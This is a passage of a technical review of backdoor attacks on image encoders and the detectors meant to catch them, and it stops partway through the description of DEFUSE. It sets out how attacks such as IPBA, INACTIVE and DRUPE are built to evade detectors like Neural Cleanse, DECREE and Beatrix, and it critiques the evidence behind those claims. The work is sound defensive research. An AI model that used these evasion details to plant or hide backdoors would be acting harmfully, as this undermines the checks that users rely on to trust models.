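| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 99.94% | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 97.41% | 1.22 | 0.31 |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 99.53% | 1.37 | 0.25 |

The developers also attacked encoders pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, for three downstream tasks. The attack again succeeded at least 95% of the time, but they report no Neural Cleanse or DECREE results for those encoders.

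### Neural Cleanse: 0.98 to 1.37

All six indices are below 2, so the developers conclude that IPBA evades Neural Cleanse. The highest is 1.37, so IPBA passes more clearly than BadEncoder, which scored 1.940 on GTSRB.

The result does not show that the faint trigger helped IPBA pass. BadEncoder's white square also passed in Jia and colleagues' tests, with indices of 1.251 on STL-10 and 1.340 on SVHN. IPBA's indices on those tasks, also with CIFAR-10 encoders, were 1.11 and 1.32. The 0.02 difference on SVHN is much smaller than the 0.84 difference between the indices reported by the two teams that scanned white-square backdoors on that task.

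The developers did not scan any clean classifiers. One scan of a clean GTSRB classifier would have shown whether IPBA's indices of 1.16 and 1.22 are normal for this task. A classifier's index should be that of its class with the smallest norm. If the norms of 43 clean classes followed a bell curve, the smallest would be more than 1.22 standard deviations below the median over 99% of the time, so IPBA's indices are oddly low even for a clean classifier. Perhaps the norms do not follow a bell curve and the small ones bunch together. The GTSRB classifier that Feng and colleagues built without the attacker's class also had a fairly low index, 1.49.

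### DECREE: 0.19 to 0.37

Every score is above 0.1, so the developers conclude that IPBA evades DECREE. They describe these as the scores of IPBA's triggers, but each score measures the pattern that DECREE's own search finds.

Feng and colleagues state that DECREE covers fixed triggers with a success rate above 99%. IPBA's trigger changes from image to image, and only two of the six encoders reached 99%, so they would have expected DECREE to miss this attack.

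All six scores exceed the 0.154 of the clean ResNet-18 example in the DECREE paper, and the highest, 0.37, is more than twice that. IPBA may leave no trace that DECREE can measure. But federated encoders, which are trained by several clients, might score higher than centrally trained ones, in which case even 0.37 could be low for a federated encoder. The published scores fit both explanations because the developers scanned no clean encoder for comparison.

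When Feng and colleagues modified a patch attack to evade their own detector, DECREE, it scored 0.276 but had a success rate of only 31%. IPBA scored 0.37 with a success rate of 93.68%. If IPBA's scores are right, the trade-off between evasion and attack success evidently doesn't apply to every kind of attack, though the easiest way to avoid it is to use a trigger outside DECREE's scope.

The three encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.19, 0.26 and 0.37. DECREE examines only the encoder, so the downstream task cannot affect the score directly. The spread must come from the different attack targets, the training runs or the trigger search. Repeated runs would have helped separate these causes, but the table gives only one value per case.

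On ordinary SVHN images, the classifier built on the backdoored CIFAR-10 encoder was 71.03% accurate, compared with 63.52% for the one built on the clean encoder. There is no obvious reason a backdoor would improve a digit classifier, and three of the six backdoored encoders gave higher accuracy than the clean ones. The simplest explanation is that results vary a lot between training runs, which could also change an anomaly index or a DECREE score.

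### How much six misses can show

Each of the two detectors flagged none of six. The calculation used earlier for false alarms gives the highest detection rate p that is still compatible with this:

(1 − p)^6 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

A detector that catches 39% of IPBA encoders would miss all six about 5% of the time, and one that catches 25% would miss all six about 18% of the time. Both detectors could therefore be catching one IPBA encoder in four, so saying that they do not detect IPBA is too strong.

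The calculation assumes that the six results are independent, but they are not fully independent. The encoders share the same architecture, training method and attack, and each group of three shares its pre-training data. They do appear to be different encoders, since their DECREE scores all differ. In the worst case, encoders with the same pre-training data would always get the same verdict, which would leave only two independent results and raise the bound to 78%.

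Even 78% is well below the 99.1% of backdoored encoders that DECREE caught in its original evaluation. If the developers ran DECREE correctly, the data do support the claim that it is worse at finding IPBA than at finding the attacks it was built for.

### STRIP and Grad-CAM: verdicts from figures

The paper's conclusions about STRIP and Grad-CAM rest only on visual evidence. For STRIP, the paper plots the entropies of clean and triggered images and concludes that no effective threshold separates them. It reports neither an AUROC nor a true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, so readers can't tell how many triggered images STRIP still catches.

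It would be unsurprising if STRIP failed to detect a faint trigger that differs from image to image. The failure would also be little evidence of stealth, since STRIP's histograms in the GhostEncoder evaluation overlapped even for BadEncoder's visible white square.

For Grad-CAM, the developers compare heatmaps from a clean model and one attacked with IPBA. They find the heatmaps very similar and conclude that IPBA resists defences based on Grad-CAM. This is the only one of the four tests that includes a clean model for comparison, but it has no decision rule or similarity score, and the discussion does not name the class that each heatmap explains. The images show at most that the heatmaps did not highlight the trigger in the examples chosen.

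Most of the same researchers used Grad-CAM again on their next attack. *HPE* (Wang, Song et al., 2026) reports heatmaps that focus clearly on the trigger and ignore the rest of the picture. It still presents this result under the heading of resistance to Grad-CAM, because the heatmaps for ordinary images look normal. Both papers claim resistance, IPBA from heatmaps that resembled each other and HPE from heatmaps that pointed at the trigger, so it is hard to see what result would have counted as detection.

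### Controls and the appendix

The appendix adds seven more defences. One is Activation Clustering, which looks for a class whose training images split into two groups inside the network. The developers assumed the defender had labels for the data, which is generous in this setting. The attacker's class scored lower than some ordinary classes, so the method failed to single it out.

The other six defences run on the server and filter or reweight what the clients send. IPBA's success rate stayed above 90% under all of them. On STL-10, some of these defences reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Krum, for example, lowered it from 87.19% to 75.15%. IPBA's developers describe the accuracy as relatively stable.

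The main text and appendix report no Neural Cleanse, DECREE or STRIP results for a clean model, and no results for any of the four detectors on an attack it is known to catch. The tests with other data distributions and less frequent attacks measure the backdoor's success rate without running a detector. The paper also doesn't test a defender who knows about IPBA and adapts a detector to it.

BADFSS, an earlier attack that uses a visible trigger on federated encoders, was an obvious comparison because the IPBA paper already used it as a baseline for attack success. The paper plots BADFSS's embeddings, in which clean and triggered images form two separate clusters, and says any clustering algorithm could easily detect them. But it reports Activation Clustering results only for IPBA, so that claim remains untested.

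BADFSS might not have worked as a positive control for every detector. In the original *BADFSS* paper, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had the server scan each client's encoder with Neural Cleanse or DECREE and reject any that were flagged. They found that both detectors had limited effect, and suggest that their attack makes triggered images less alike than usual. The two separate clusters in the IPBA paper seem to be evidence against this. A DECREE score for BADFSS from the same code would have helped settle the question.

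A federated version of BadEncoder succeeded only 60.35% of the time when Zhang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, so a detector could miss it because the backdoor was weak. The better choice is a BadEncoder model trained in the ordinary way, which DECREE is known to catch.

To study the parts of its attack, the IPBA paper also tested a version with no limit on how visible the trigger could be. This version succeeded 95.27% of the time, and its signal-to-noise ratio implies a typical change of more than 100 brightness levels. Running the detectors on both versions would have tested directly whether the trigger's faintness hides the backdoor. If the visible version had also passed, something else about the attack or the encoders would have been hiding it.

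The HPE paper added Beatrix, a detector that measures how far an image's features deviate from those of clean images. Beatrix clearly separated BadEncoder's triggered images from clean ones, while HPE's triggered images partly overlapped with them. The comparison with BadEncoder shows that Beatrix was working, but none of IPBA's four tests shows this about its detector.

### The case for running detectors at their defaults

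Running a few published detectors at their default settings is common practice, and one good reason is that it takes little time, which suits researchers whose main subject is an attack. On Feng and colleagues' hardware, a Neural Cleanse scan took 4.5 minutes on STL-10, 5.4 on SVHN and 16.1 on GTSRB. At those speeds, and assuming CIFAR-10 takes about as long as STL-10, the six scans in the IPBA paper would take just under an hour. DECREE is faster still.

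Developers who want their attack to pass have a motive, even if an unconscious one, to choose settings that weaken the detector. Using the published defaults also limits their freedom to do this and lets readers compare papers. IPBA's 1.32 on SVHN can be compared with BadEncoder's 1.340 only because both teams used the same scale.

That comparability is limited, because a default threshold does not standardize the downstream classifier, the images used for the trigger search or the random starting point. Any of these could explain why the two teams' white-square results on SVHN disagree. DECREE's threshold of 0.1 may also suit some models better than others. It came from centrally trained encoders and CLIP models, and the IPBA paper does not show that it suits federated ones.

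Leaving out controls is also harder to justify because the scans are quick. The developers had to build clean encoders and classifiers to report clean accuracy, so scanning the clean classifiers would have taken roughly another hour.

The strongest defence of the practice is that it supports a modest claim, that Neural Cleanse and DECREE flagged none of six IPBA encoders at their published thresholds. This is useful because many users who check an encoder at all will run a released tool without changing its settings, and they would probably get a clean verdict on one of these encoders. The claim does not depend on testing an informed defender, and a clean control would not change it.

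The IPBA paper concludes that existing defences are insufficient against its attack and that specially designed ones are needed. Tests with the panel can't establish this, because they didn't include a defender who lowers a threshold after scanning clean encoders, one who changes STRIP's blending weights, or any detector built for whole-image triggers.

The test of EmInspector, one of the six server-side defences, comes closest to supporting the wider claim because EmInspector was designed for federated encoders. It looks for malicious clients by inspecting the embeddings their encoders produce. IPBA still succeeded against it 95.47% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.32% on STL-10.

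EmInspector can work in this setting. *ADCA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on another attack from an overlapping group of researchers, in which five of 25 clients cooperate. EmInspector cut the attack's success rate to 45–51%, while four other defences left it at 85% or more. IPBA's result under EmInspector is therefore better evidence than its Neural Cleanse result, although the IPBA and ADCA papers used different numbers of malicious clients, which could explain part of the gap. *ADCA* still concludes that existing defences are ineffective against its attack.

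## A wider panel that included a detectable attack for comparison

None of the four tests in the IPBA paper included an attack that the detector should have caught. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2025, included one in a single test, and that test is more informative than the rest of its panel. These are not the Zhang and colleagues who introduced BADFSS.

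In their attack, INACTIVE, the attacker controls the training, as in BadEncoder. A small neural network slightly recolours the whole of each image, and the change differs from image to image. On CIFAR-10 encoders the typical change is about 4 brightness levels out of 255. The panel consists of the four detectors in the IPBA paper, two others called Beatrix and ASSET, some tests with image noise, and a defence that Zhang and colleagues designed against their own attack.

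### The four familiar detectors

| Pre-training data | Downstream task | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse index | DECREE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 99.68% | 1.17 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.79% | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 98.73% | 1.61 | 0.15 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 99.58% | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 99.76% | 1.23 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 97.97% | 1.43 | 0.20 |

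INACTIVE passes both detectors in all six cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute the DECREE result to the invisible trigger, which breaks DECREE's assumption that the trigger is a patch. DECREE's inventors had already stated this limit.

They report no DECREE score for a clean encoder, although they had two ideal ones for comparison and scanning them would have taken well under a minute. They made their backdoored encoders from these two, which Jia and colleagues had released with BadEncoder, so the three CIFAR-10 encoders in the table all started as the same network. That network has one DECREE score, apart from some randomness in the search, but the three encoders made from it scored 0.15, 0.25 and 0.39, so the attack probably changed the score. If the clean encoder scored near 0.154, as the clean ResNet-18 in the DECREE paper did, the attack probably raised it. A defender who knew how clean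 encoders of this kind score might then find 0.39 suspicious, even though DECREE's rule only flags low scores.

BadEncoder, whose trigger is a fixed white square, passed Neural Cleanse on the same three tasks as INACTIVE, and its SVHN index of 1.340 was lower than INACTIVE's 1.42. INACTIVE's variable trigger may therefore make no difference to the index, although Zhang and colleagues say that INACTIVE passes because its trigger differs from image to image.

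The STRIP and Grad-CAM results are again presented only as figures, with no score. The STRIP entropies of clean and triggered images overlap considerably, as they did even for BadEncoder in the GhostEncoder evaluation. The Grad-CAM heatmaps of clean and triggered images look alike, and Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that INACTIVE withstands defences based on Grad-CAM.

### How Beatrix scores an image

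Like STRIP, Beatrix checks single inputs, but it looks at the activity inside the network instead of the final prediction. Ma, Wang and colleagues designed it in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) for triggers that differ from image to image. Their idea is that a triggered image may get the same label as a real truck but activate an unusual combination of features.

Beatrix takes the output of one layer, in which each channel has several values. For each pair of channels, it multiplies their values position by position and adds up the products. These sums form a table called a Gram matrix. If channel A has the values 1 and 2 and channel B has 3 and 0, their entry is 1 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 3. If B's values change to 0 and 3, the entry rises to 6, although neither channel's total activity has changed. The Gram matrix therefore records which features occur together.

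Beatrix also computes versions of the matrix in which it first raises the values to a higher power, which emphasises strong activations. Ma and colleagues found that powers up to four were enough. The rest of the method resembles the outlier test in Neural Cleanse:

1. For each entry, find the median and the median absolute deviation over clean images of one class. The normal band is the median plus or minus 10 times that deviation.
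2. For a new image, give every entry inside its band a score of 0. An entry above the band scores (value − top) ÷ top, and one below it scores (bottom − value) ÷ bottom.
3. Average the scores of all entries.
4. Flag the image if the average exceeds a threshold set from clean images, for instance the value that 95% of them stay below.

If an entry has a median of 10 and a median absolute deviation of 0.5, its band runs from 5 to 15. Beatrix scores a value of 18 at 0.2 and any value inside the band, such as 10 or 14, at 0.

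Ma and colleagues gave Beatrix 30 clean images per class, though it could identify the attacker's class with 8. On ordinary classifiers with triggers that varied between images, Beatrix detected 99.8% of triggered images on GTSRB and 99.0% on CIFAR-10, while STRIP detected 23.0% and 20.9%. Beatrix also detected 98.5% of images with a reflection blended over the whole picture, at a false positive rate of 1%.

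They then ran Beatrix directly on the embeddings of two encoders that Jia and colleagues had backdoored with BadEncoder. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 99.8% of the triggered images on an ImageNet encoder and all of them on CLIP. So Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that was designed for varying triggers and had already worked on encoders. INACTIVE fits Beatrix's intended scope much more clearly than it fits that of DECREE or Neural Cleanse.

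### BadEncoder as a positive control

For each of two pre-training datasets, Zhang and colleagues backdoored one encoder with BadEncoder and another with INACTIVE. They gave Beatrix 500 clean and 500 triggered images per encoder.

| Encoder | Attack | Triggered images flagged, of 500 | Clean images flagged, of 500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadEncoder | 499 | 24 | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | INACTIVE | 0 | 24 | 47.6% |
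| STL-10 | BadEncoder | 458 | 24 | 93.4% |
| STL-10 | INACTIVE | 5 | 24 | 48.1% |

Without the BadEncoder rows, the zero could mean that Zhang and colleagues had made a mistake in the code, read the wrong layer, used too few clean images or set the threshold too high. Beatrix might also not work on small CIFAR-10 encoders, since Ma and colleagues had tried it only on larger ones. Any of these problems would probably have spoiled the BadEncoder result too, but the same procedure caught 499 of 500 there at the same false positive rate, so the difference probably comes from the attack.

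This comparison served as a positive control and took little extra work. Zhang and colleagues needed a BadEncoder encoder, whose training code is public, and one more run of a detector that takes a tiny fraction of a second per image. The attack success rates near 99% also rule out a weak backdoor as the reason Beatrix found nothing.

The false positive rate is the same in every row, so the detection rates are directly comparable. The four identical counts are a little odd, though, because if the threshold had been set on other clean images, the counts would usually differ by several images by chance, and all four would match less than once in a thousand tries. Zhang and colleagues probably set the threshold using these same 500 images. If so, the comparison between attacks still holds, but 4.8% is a setting rather than a measurement of how often Beatrix would raise false alarms on new images.

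The BadEncoder control uses a white square that, unlike INACTIVE's trigger, is visible, local and fixed, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters. A control with a faint trigger would have been more informative. Zhang and colleagues had planted CTRL's frequency-based trigger in a CIFAR-10 encoder with the BadEncoder method, and it succeeded 97.95% of the time on GTSRB. Running Beatrix on that encoder would have shown whether the detector misses faint whole-image triggers in general or only INACTIVE's.

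Ma and colleagues had already shown that Beatrix, their own detector, could be evaded. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier so that triggered images produced activity like that of clean ones. At a medium strength, Beatrix's detection rate at 1% false positives fell to 51.7%, while the attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time. At a higher strength, the detection rate fell to 14.0%, but accuracy on ordinary images dropped from 92.7% to 69.5%. INACTIVE seems to evade Beatrix with a much smaller loss of accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 encoders, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points on STL-10 and 2.7 on GTSRB, and accuracy on SVHN rose.

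### Worse than random guessing

Zhang and colleagues describe Beatrix's accuracy of below 50% on INACTIVE as "like random guessing". The counts do not fit that description.

A detector that guessed while flagging 4.8% of images would flag about 24 of the 500 triggered images as well as 24 of the clean ones. Its accuracy would be 50%. Beatrix flagged 0, and 47.6% is the lowest accuracy it could possibly get with 24 false alarms. If triggered and clean images had scored alike, each of the 24 highest scores would have been equally likely to belong to either group. The chance that all 24 belonged to clean images would be about

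(1/2)^24 ≈ 1 in 17 million

On the STL-10 encoder, Beatrix flagged 29 images, only 5 of which had the trigger. By the same calculation, the chance of a split at least that uneven is about 1 in 3,700.

So the scores do carry information about the trigger, but the highest scores tend to indicate clean images rather than triggered ones. One possible reason is that INACTIVE makes triggered images look unusually normal. Clean photographs of trucks vary, and a few are odd enough to exceed the threshold. Triggered images may all have embeddings so close to the attack target's that none exceeds it.

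Another result in the INACTIVE paper is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between groups of embeddings with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence between triggered images and the attack target fell from 0.50 early in the backdoor training to 0.0017 later, while the divergence between clean and triggered images rose from 12.8 to 19.0. They present the growing separation as evidence that the attack works, but a defender might find it too.

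If triggered images score unusually low, a two-sided test that flags the lowest 2.5% of scores as well as the highest 2.5% could catch them. This is only an inference from the counts, and the test could fail in at least two ways. Triggered scores might be bunched in the middle of the clean range rather than at the bottom. Or most clean images might already score 0, since Beatrix ignores everything inside its wide bands, and then no image could score lower. An informed defender could narrow the bands to bring out differences near the centre, but that modified detector would need its own testing.

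Only the raw scores can settle this. The paper plots them and describes the clean and triggered histograms as overlapping considerably, but it gives no AUROC. The count of 0 in 500 still allows an AUROC as high as 476 ÷ 500, or 0.952, because each triggered image scored below 24 of the clean ones but could have outscored the other 476. An AUROC well below 0.5 would support the two-sided test, one near 0.5 would leave the question open, and one well above 0.5 would mean that the threshold was the problem.

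### ASSET on a fully poisoned dataset

Unlike the rest of the panel, *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is designed to find poisoned images in a training set. The defender has the whole suspect set and a small collection of unlabeled clean images, 1,000 in most of the tests.

ASSET trains a separate detector network with two opposing goals. It repeats these steps on small batches of images:

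1. On the clean images, adjust the network to make its output values as equal as possible.
2. On the suspect images, adjust it to make its output values as unequal as possible.

The clean images in the suspect set resemble those in the clean collection, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Only step 2 affects the poisoned images, and their outputs are much more uneven.

When poisoned images are rare, most images in step 2 are clean, and the push can overwhelm step 1. ASSET therefore runs a smaller search inside the main loop. It takes features from a model trained on the suspect data, uses a small network to pick the most suspicious images in each batch, and applies step 2 only to those.

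The last stage sets the threshold. Pan and colleagues assume the attacker poisoned at most half of the training set. ASSET temporarily sets aside the half with the most uneven outputs, which should include every poisoned image, and fits a bell curve to the rest. It then flags any image that lies very far from that curve.

In their tests with SimCLR encoders on CIFAR-10, ASSET found between 91.5% and 97.4% of the poisoned images for three attacks, with false positive rates below 1%. One of the three was CTRL, which uses a faint trigger spread across the whole image. In two tests where half of a labelled training set contained the trigger, ASSET missed at most 8 of 25,000 poisoned images.

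Zhang and colleagues added INACTIVE's trigger to CIFAR-10 images, trained a ResNet-18 on the result and ran ASSET, which flagged 7.14% of the triggered images and 1.8% of the clean ones. They conclude that INACTIVE largely evades ASSET, though they report using a poisoning rate of 100%.

Taken literally, this would make the test impossible to pass. If all 50,000 images carry the trigger, ASSET sets aside the most uneven 25,000 and fits its curve to the other 25,000, which are triggered too. ASSET would then treat triggered images as normal and flag only the exceptions among them, however well the earlier steps had separated triggered images from the clean collection. One would expect a detection rate of a few per cent, and even a plain white square trigger might be detected no more often.

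The literal reading may be wrong, because a false positive rate requires some clean images. Zhang and colleagues could have added clean images for the measurement, or the 100% could refer to one class. They name class 0 as the target label, and if they added the trigger only to images in that class, and to all of them, the rate for the whole dataset would be 10%. ASSET easily detects other attacks at that rate, so the 7.14% would then be good evidence that it misses INACTIVE. It is unclear from the published description which of these they did.

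Pan and colleagues report that ASSET detects 99.5% of images with a simple patch trigger when 5% of a labelled training set is poisoned. Running that case through the same code as a control, and then running INACTIVE at 5%, would have given a result as clear as the Beatrix one.

Someone who downloads an INACTIVE encoder has no training set on which to run ASSET, so even if ASSET reliably missed the attack, that would be little evidence about the user's risk.

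### Image noise and the adaptive defence

Zhang and colleagues also tested, without using a detector, whether ordinary image processing would disable the backdoor. They applied JPEG compression, salt-and-pepper noise (random white and black pixels) and Poisson noise (the graininess of a camera sensor) at various strengths, using a CIFAR-10 encoder applied to STL-10. INACTIVE's success rate stayed high in most cases, and was nearly 100% under Poisson noise. For comparison, a version of the attack without one of its components succeeded only 12% to 61% of the time under the same noise.

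The adaptive defence builds on the same idea. Zhang and colleagues assume a defender who can act only while training and using the downstream classifier. The defender knows that INACTIVE changes hue, saturation and brightness, and so adds the noise to those three quantities at both stages, instead of to the usual red, green and blue values. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the accuracy on ordinary images.

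| Task | No defence | Salt-and-pepper noise | Poisson noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98.73% / 79.15% | 100% / 81.96% | 100% / 81.81% |
| STL-10 | 99.68% / 74.02% | 99.38% / 73.81% | 99.41% / 73.65% |
| SVHN | 98.79% / 63.67% | 95.34% / 60.17% | 91.11% / 60.65% |

They conclude that the success rate is unaffected. That is true on GTSRB and STL-10, but on SVHN the rate fell by up to 7.7 points, which is too little to help a user.

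This is a weak version of an informed defender. It uses only one fact about the attack, its colour space, and combines it with two kinds of noise that had already failed in the earlier tests. There was little reason to expect this defence to work, because random noise changes each pixel independently and its effects tend to average out over an image, whereas the trigger has an organised pattern that the encoder has learned to recognise.

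Zhang and colleagues also assume a more limited defender here than in the rest of the paper. A user who has the encoder can inspect it, as they do when they run DECREE. Since their code is public, an informed defender could backdoor an encoder, generate thousands of triggered images and train a detector on the embeddings. The defender could also retune Beatrix, starting with the low scores. Zhang and colleagues try neither, and the adaptive defence they test is only meant to disable the trigger.

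In Pan and colleagues' tests of ASSET, giving the attacker every detail of the detector cut the detection rate for the simple patch trigger from 99.5% to 60.6%. The rate recovered to 99.7% when the defender switched to a network the attacker had not planned for.

*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports that existing detectors struggle with its attack, but that its own adaptive defence nullifies the backdoor by targeting the co-occurrence that the attack relies on. The equivalent for INACTIVE would be a detector aimed at the tight cluster of triggered embeddings that Zhang and colleagues measured.

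## Earlier attacks retested with detectors from 2025 and 2026

An attack paper can test only existing detectors, so a later detector may overturn its conclusions. This happened to DRUPE, an attack that Tao and colleagues presented in 2024. Several of them had also worked on DECREE, a detector that relies on triggered images having tightly clustered embeddings. DRUPE uses an ordinary patch trigger but spreads those embeddings out to resemble clean ones, so DECREE misses it. Within a year, a new detector called DeDe separated DRUPE's triggered images from clean ones almost perfectly.

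Three more detectors for encoders followed in 2026: BackdoorIDS in March, the Platonic Defense in June and DEFUSE in August. Largely the same team, led by Tuo Chen, built the last two. All four check one image at a time, as STRIP does, and none determines whether the encoder itself is backdoored.

DeDe, the Platonic Defense and DEFUSE all look for a mismatch between a picture and its embedding. For the attack to work, the encoder has to give a picture of a ship a truck-like embedding. An attacker can rearrange the embeddings, as DRUPE does, but removing the mismatch would also weaken the attack.

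### DeDe: redrawing an image from its embedding

A decoder works in the opposite direction from an encoder and turns an embedding back into an image. *DeDe* trains one for the suspect encoder:

1. Collect unlabelled images and record the suspect encoder's embedding of each.
2. Cover a random 90% of every image. Give the decoder the uncovered pieces and the embedding, and train it to redraw the whole image.
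3. When a new image arrives, cover 99% of it, so that the decoder has to rely almost entirely on the embedding.
4. Add up the squared differences between the pixels of the image and those of the redrawn version. Flag the image if this error is more than 1.5 times the average error during training.

A clean image of a ship has a ship-like embedding, so the decoder produces something like the original. If the image contains a white square that triggers the backdoor, its embedding is truck-like and the decoder produces a truck or a meaningless mixture, so the reconstruction error is large.

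The defender needs the encoder and a set of images, which can come from a public dataset or from the pre-training data, even if slightly under 1% of the images carry the trigger.

The DeDe paper tested its detector on five attacks, with the trigger on half of the test images. The AUROC ranged from 0.912 on CTRL to 1.0 on the CLIP attack of Carlini and Terzis, which the newer papers call CLIP Backdoor. On DRUPE it was 0.997, with a true positive rate of 97.6% and a false positive rate of 2.4%.

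These two rates add up to 100%, as do those for the other four attacks, apart from rounding. In a test set that is half triggered, this happens when a detector flags exactly as many images as carry the trigger. A fixed threshold of 1.5 times the training error would be unlikely to do that for all five attacks, so the rates probably come from a threshold chosen using the test labels. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, but a user who applies the published rule could get quite different rates.

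The DeDe paper also adjusts the method for CTRL, whose triggered images land in an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, by covering only 75% of each training image and filling the empty region with random embeddings. A user who did not know about the attack would have had no reason to make either change, so the 0.912 applies to a defender who knows about it.

In a second experiment, 1% of the images used to train a downstream classifier carried the trigger, and DeDe filtered both the training and the test images. The attack success rate fell from above 95% to below 5% for four of the attacks, but only from 98.3% to 30.5% for BadCLIP, a 2024 attack on CLIP encoders that tunes its trigger to the model. Without the poisoned training images, BadCLIP's success rate was only 11.7%, against 10.2% for a clean encoder. The detection results for BadCLIP therefore matter mostly for zero-shot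 use or for classifiers with poisoned training data.

### BackdoorIDS: covering an image step by step

Huang and colleagues use a different sign, the way an embedding changes as parts of the image disappear. With a working trigger, the encoder largely ignores the ship, so covering bits of the ship makes almost no difference. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the ship suddenly matters again and the embedding jumps. A clean image has no such switch, and its embedding drifts gradually. BackdoorIDS checks for the jump as follows:

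1. Divide the image into 256 small squares and cover them one after another in random order.
2. Record the embedding after every step, but ignore the last quarter of the steps, when even a clean image has lost too much content.
3. Calculate the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the first five embeddings, and multiply it by a scaling factor to get a radius.
4. Group the embeddings with DBSCAN, a method that joins points into one cluster when they are linked by steps shorter than the radius. Flag the image if there is more than one cluster.

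As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first five embeddings of a triggered ship image lie 0.002 apart on average. With a scaling factor of 5, the radius is 0.01. When the trigger stops working, the embedding jumps by 0.4 and a second cluster forms. For a clean ship image, the first five embeddings might lie 0.02 apart, giving a radius of 0.1. If each later step moves the embedding by about 0.03, all the points stay in one cluster.

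The defender needs only the encoder and the image, less than any of the other three methods requires, but must choose the scaling factor. Huang and colleagues use 5 for ResNets trained from scratch and 50 for CLIP and the language model LLaVA, because clean embeddings vary less in large models. Someone with an unfamiliar encoder would have to guess or try several values on clean images.

BackdoorIDS caught 95.78% of BadEncoder's triggered images, 82.75% of DRUPE's, and 93.08% and 95.84% of BadCLIP's on two CLIP encoders. It also caught 97% of the triggered images from BadVision, an attack on the image encoder inside LLaVA that spreads its trigger over the whole picture. The BadVision result is encouraging for detecting whole-image triggers, but the test appears to have used only about 100 triggered images, since the reported percentages are round.

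The false positive rate was between 17% and 28%. With BadEncoder, where 5% of the test images carried the trigger, fewer than a quarter of the alarms were correct. Huang and colleagues count a flagged clean image as a classification error, so accuracy with BadEncoder fell from 79.11% to 65.69%. They report that using more than five embeddings in step 3 brings the false positive rate close to zero while still catching many more triggered images than older methods. That setting would be more useful in practice than the one they used for their main results.

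Their look at DRUPE is instructive. Of 632 triggered images, BackdoorIDS missed 109, but the backdoor worked on only about half of the misses. After filtering, the attack succeeded on 7.59% of all triggered images, well below the 17% that the detector missed. (The counts in this analysis give a false positive rate of 17.8%, while the main results give 19.18% for the same attack. The paper does not explain the difference.)

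### The Platonic Defense: comparing the encoder with trusted ones

Chen and colleagues check whether a suspect encoder's embedding of a picture fits the embeddings that trusted encoders give it.

Embeddings from different encoders can't be compared directly, because they have different lengths and the numbers in them have different meanings. A network therefore has to learn what a normal combination looks like:

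1. Run clean images through the suspect encoder and the trusted ones. The embeddings of one image form a matched set.
2. Make mismatched sets by combining the suspect encoder's embedding of one image with the trusted embeddings of another.
3. Train a transformer to give matched sets a high compatibility score and mismatched sets a low one.
4. Score every incoming image and flag those with low compatibility.

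The score is

compatibility = α × average cosine similarity between the suspect embedding and each trusted one + β

where the transformer has already processed the embeddings, and training also sets the numbers α and β. Step 2 removes the need for triggered images, since a ship's picture paired with a truck's embedding is roughly what a backdoor produces.

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how well this can work. If γ is the gap between the average scores of matched and mismatched sets, and κ measures how widely the scores scatter, then

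AUROC ≥ 1 − 2 × exp(−γ² / 8κ²)

A gap of 6κ guarantees an AUROC of about 0.98, but a gap of 3κ guarantees only 0.35, which is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The bound applies to random mismatches, whereas a backdoor always pushes embeddings towards the attack target. If the target is a truck and the input shows a van, the mismatch may be small.

In one comparison of training methods, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.9999 on a CLIP Backdoor encoder, but in the main results it reached at most 0.95 for either attack on CLIP. The first figure probably comes from random mismatches and the second from triggered images.

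The defender needs clean images and at least one trusted encoder. Chen and colleagues used two public encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2's image encoder, and trained the network on ImageNet photographs that the attacker had not used. They tested seven attacks on image-only encoders and two on CLIP. The AUROC averaged 0.94 for the image-only encoders, ranging from 0.84 to 1.00, and about 0.95 for CLIP. They report no true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, so it is hard to tell how many alarms a user would get.

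Older detectors did better on part of this test. Beatrix, from 2022, averaged 0.97 on the image-only encoders, and Decomp, a 2025 method for CLIP, averaged 0.99. On the two CLIP attacks, they averaged only 0.59 and 0.72, respectively. The advantage of the Platonic Defense is that it works on both kinds of encoder.

It can also repair an embedding. A second network takes the suspect embedding and the trusted ones and estimates what the suspect encoder should have produced. On the image-only encoders, this cut the average attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.60% to 66.49%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Decomp detected the triggered images well but left the success rate near 100%, because it could not correct them.

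The repair depends on the trusted encoders being clean. In a harsher test with four trusted encoders, Chen and colleagues assumed that the backdoor also affected some of them. Corrupting SigLIP2 alone raised the attack success rate to 25.7%, while corrupting any one of the other three left it at 0%. Corrupting both SigLIP2 and DINOv2, the only two that the standard version uses, raised it to 70.3%. An attacker would have to tamper with well-known public models to do this, so the risk seems small for someone who downloads them from the original publisher.

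### DEFUSE: generating a picture from the embedding

DEFUSE resembles DeDe, but it generates a new picture with a diffusion model (a network that produces images by gradually removing noise) and compares meaning instead of pixels. Chen and colleagues adapt Stable Diffusion XL, a public model that normally works from a text prompt:

1. Replace the text prompt with the suspect encoder's embedding, converted into a form that the model accepts.
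2. Fine-tune the few layers that connect the prompt to the picture, using clean public images. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it keeps its general ability to draw realistic pictures.
3. For each incoming image, generate a picture from its embedding.
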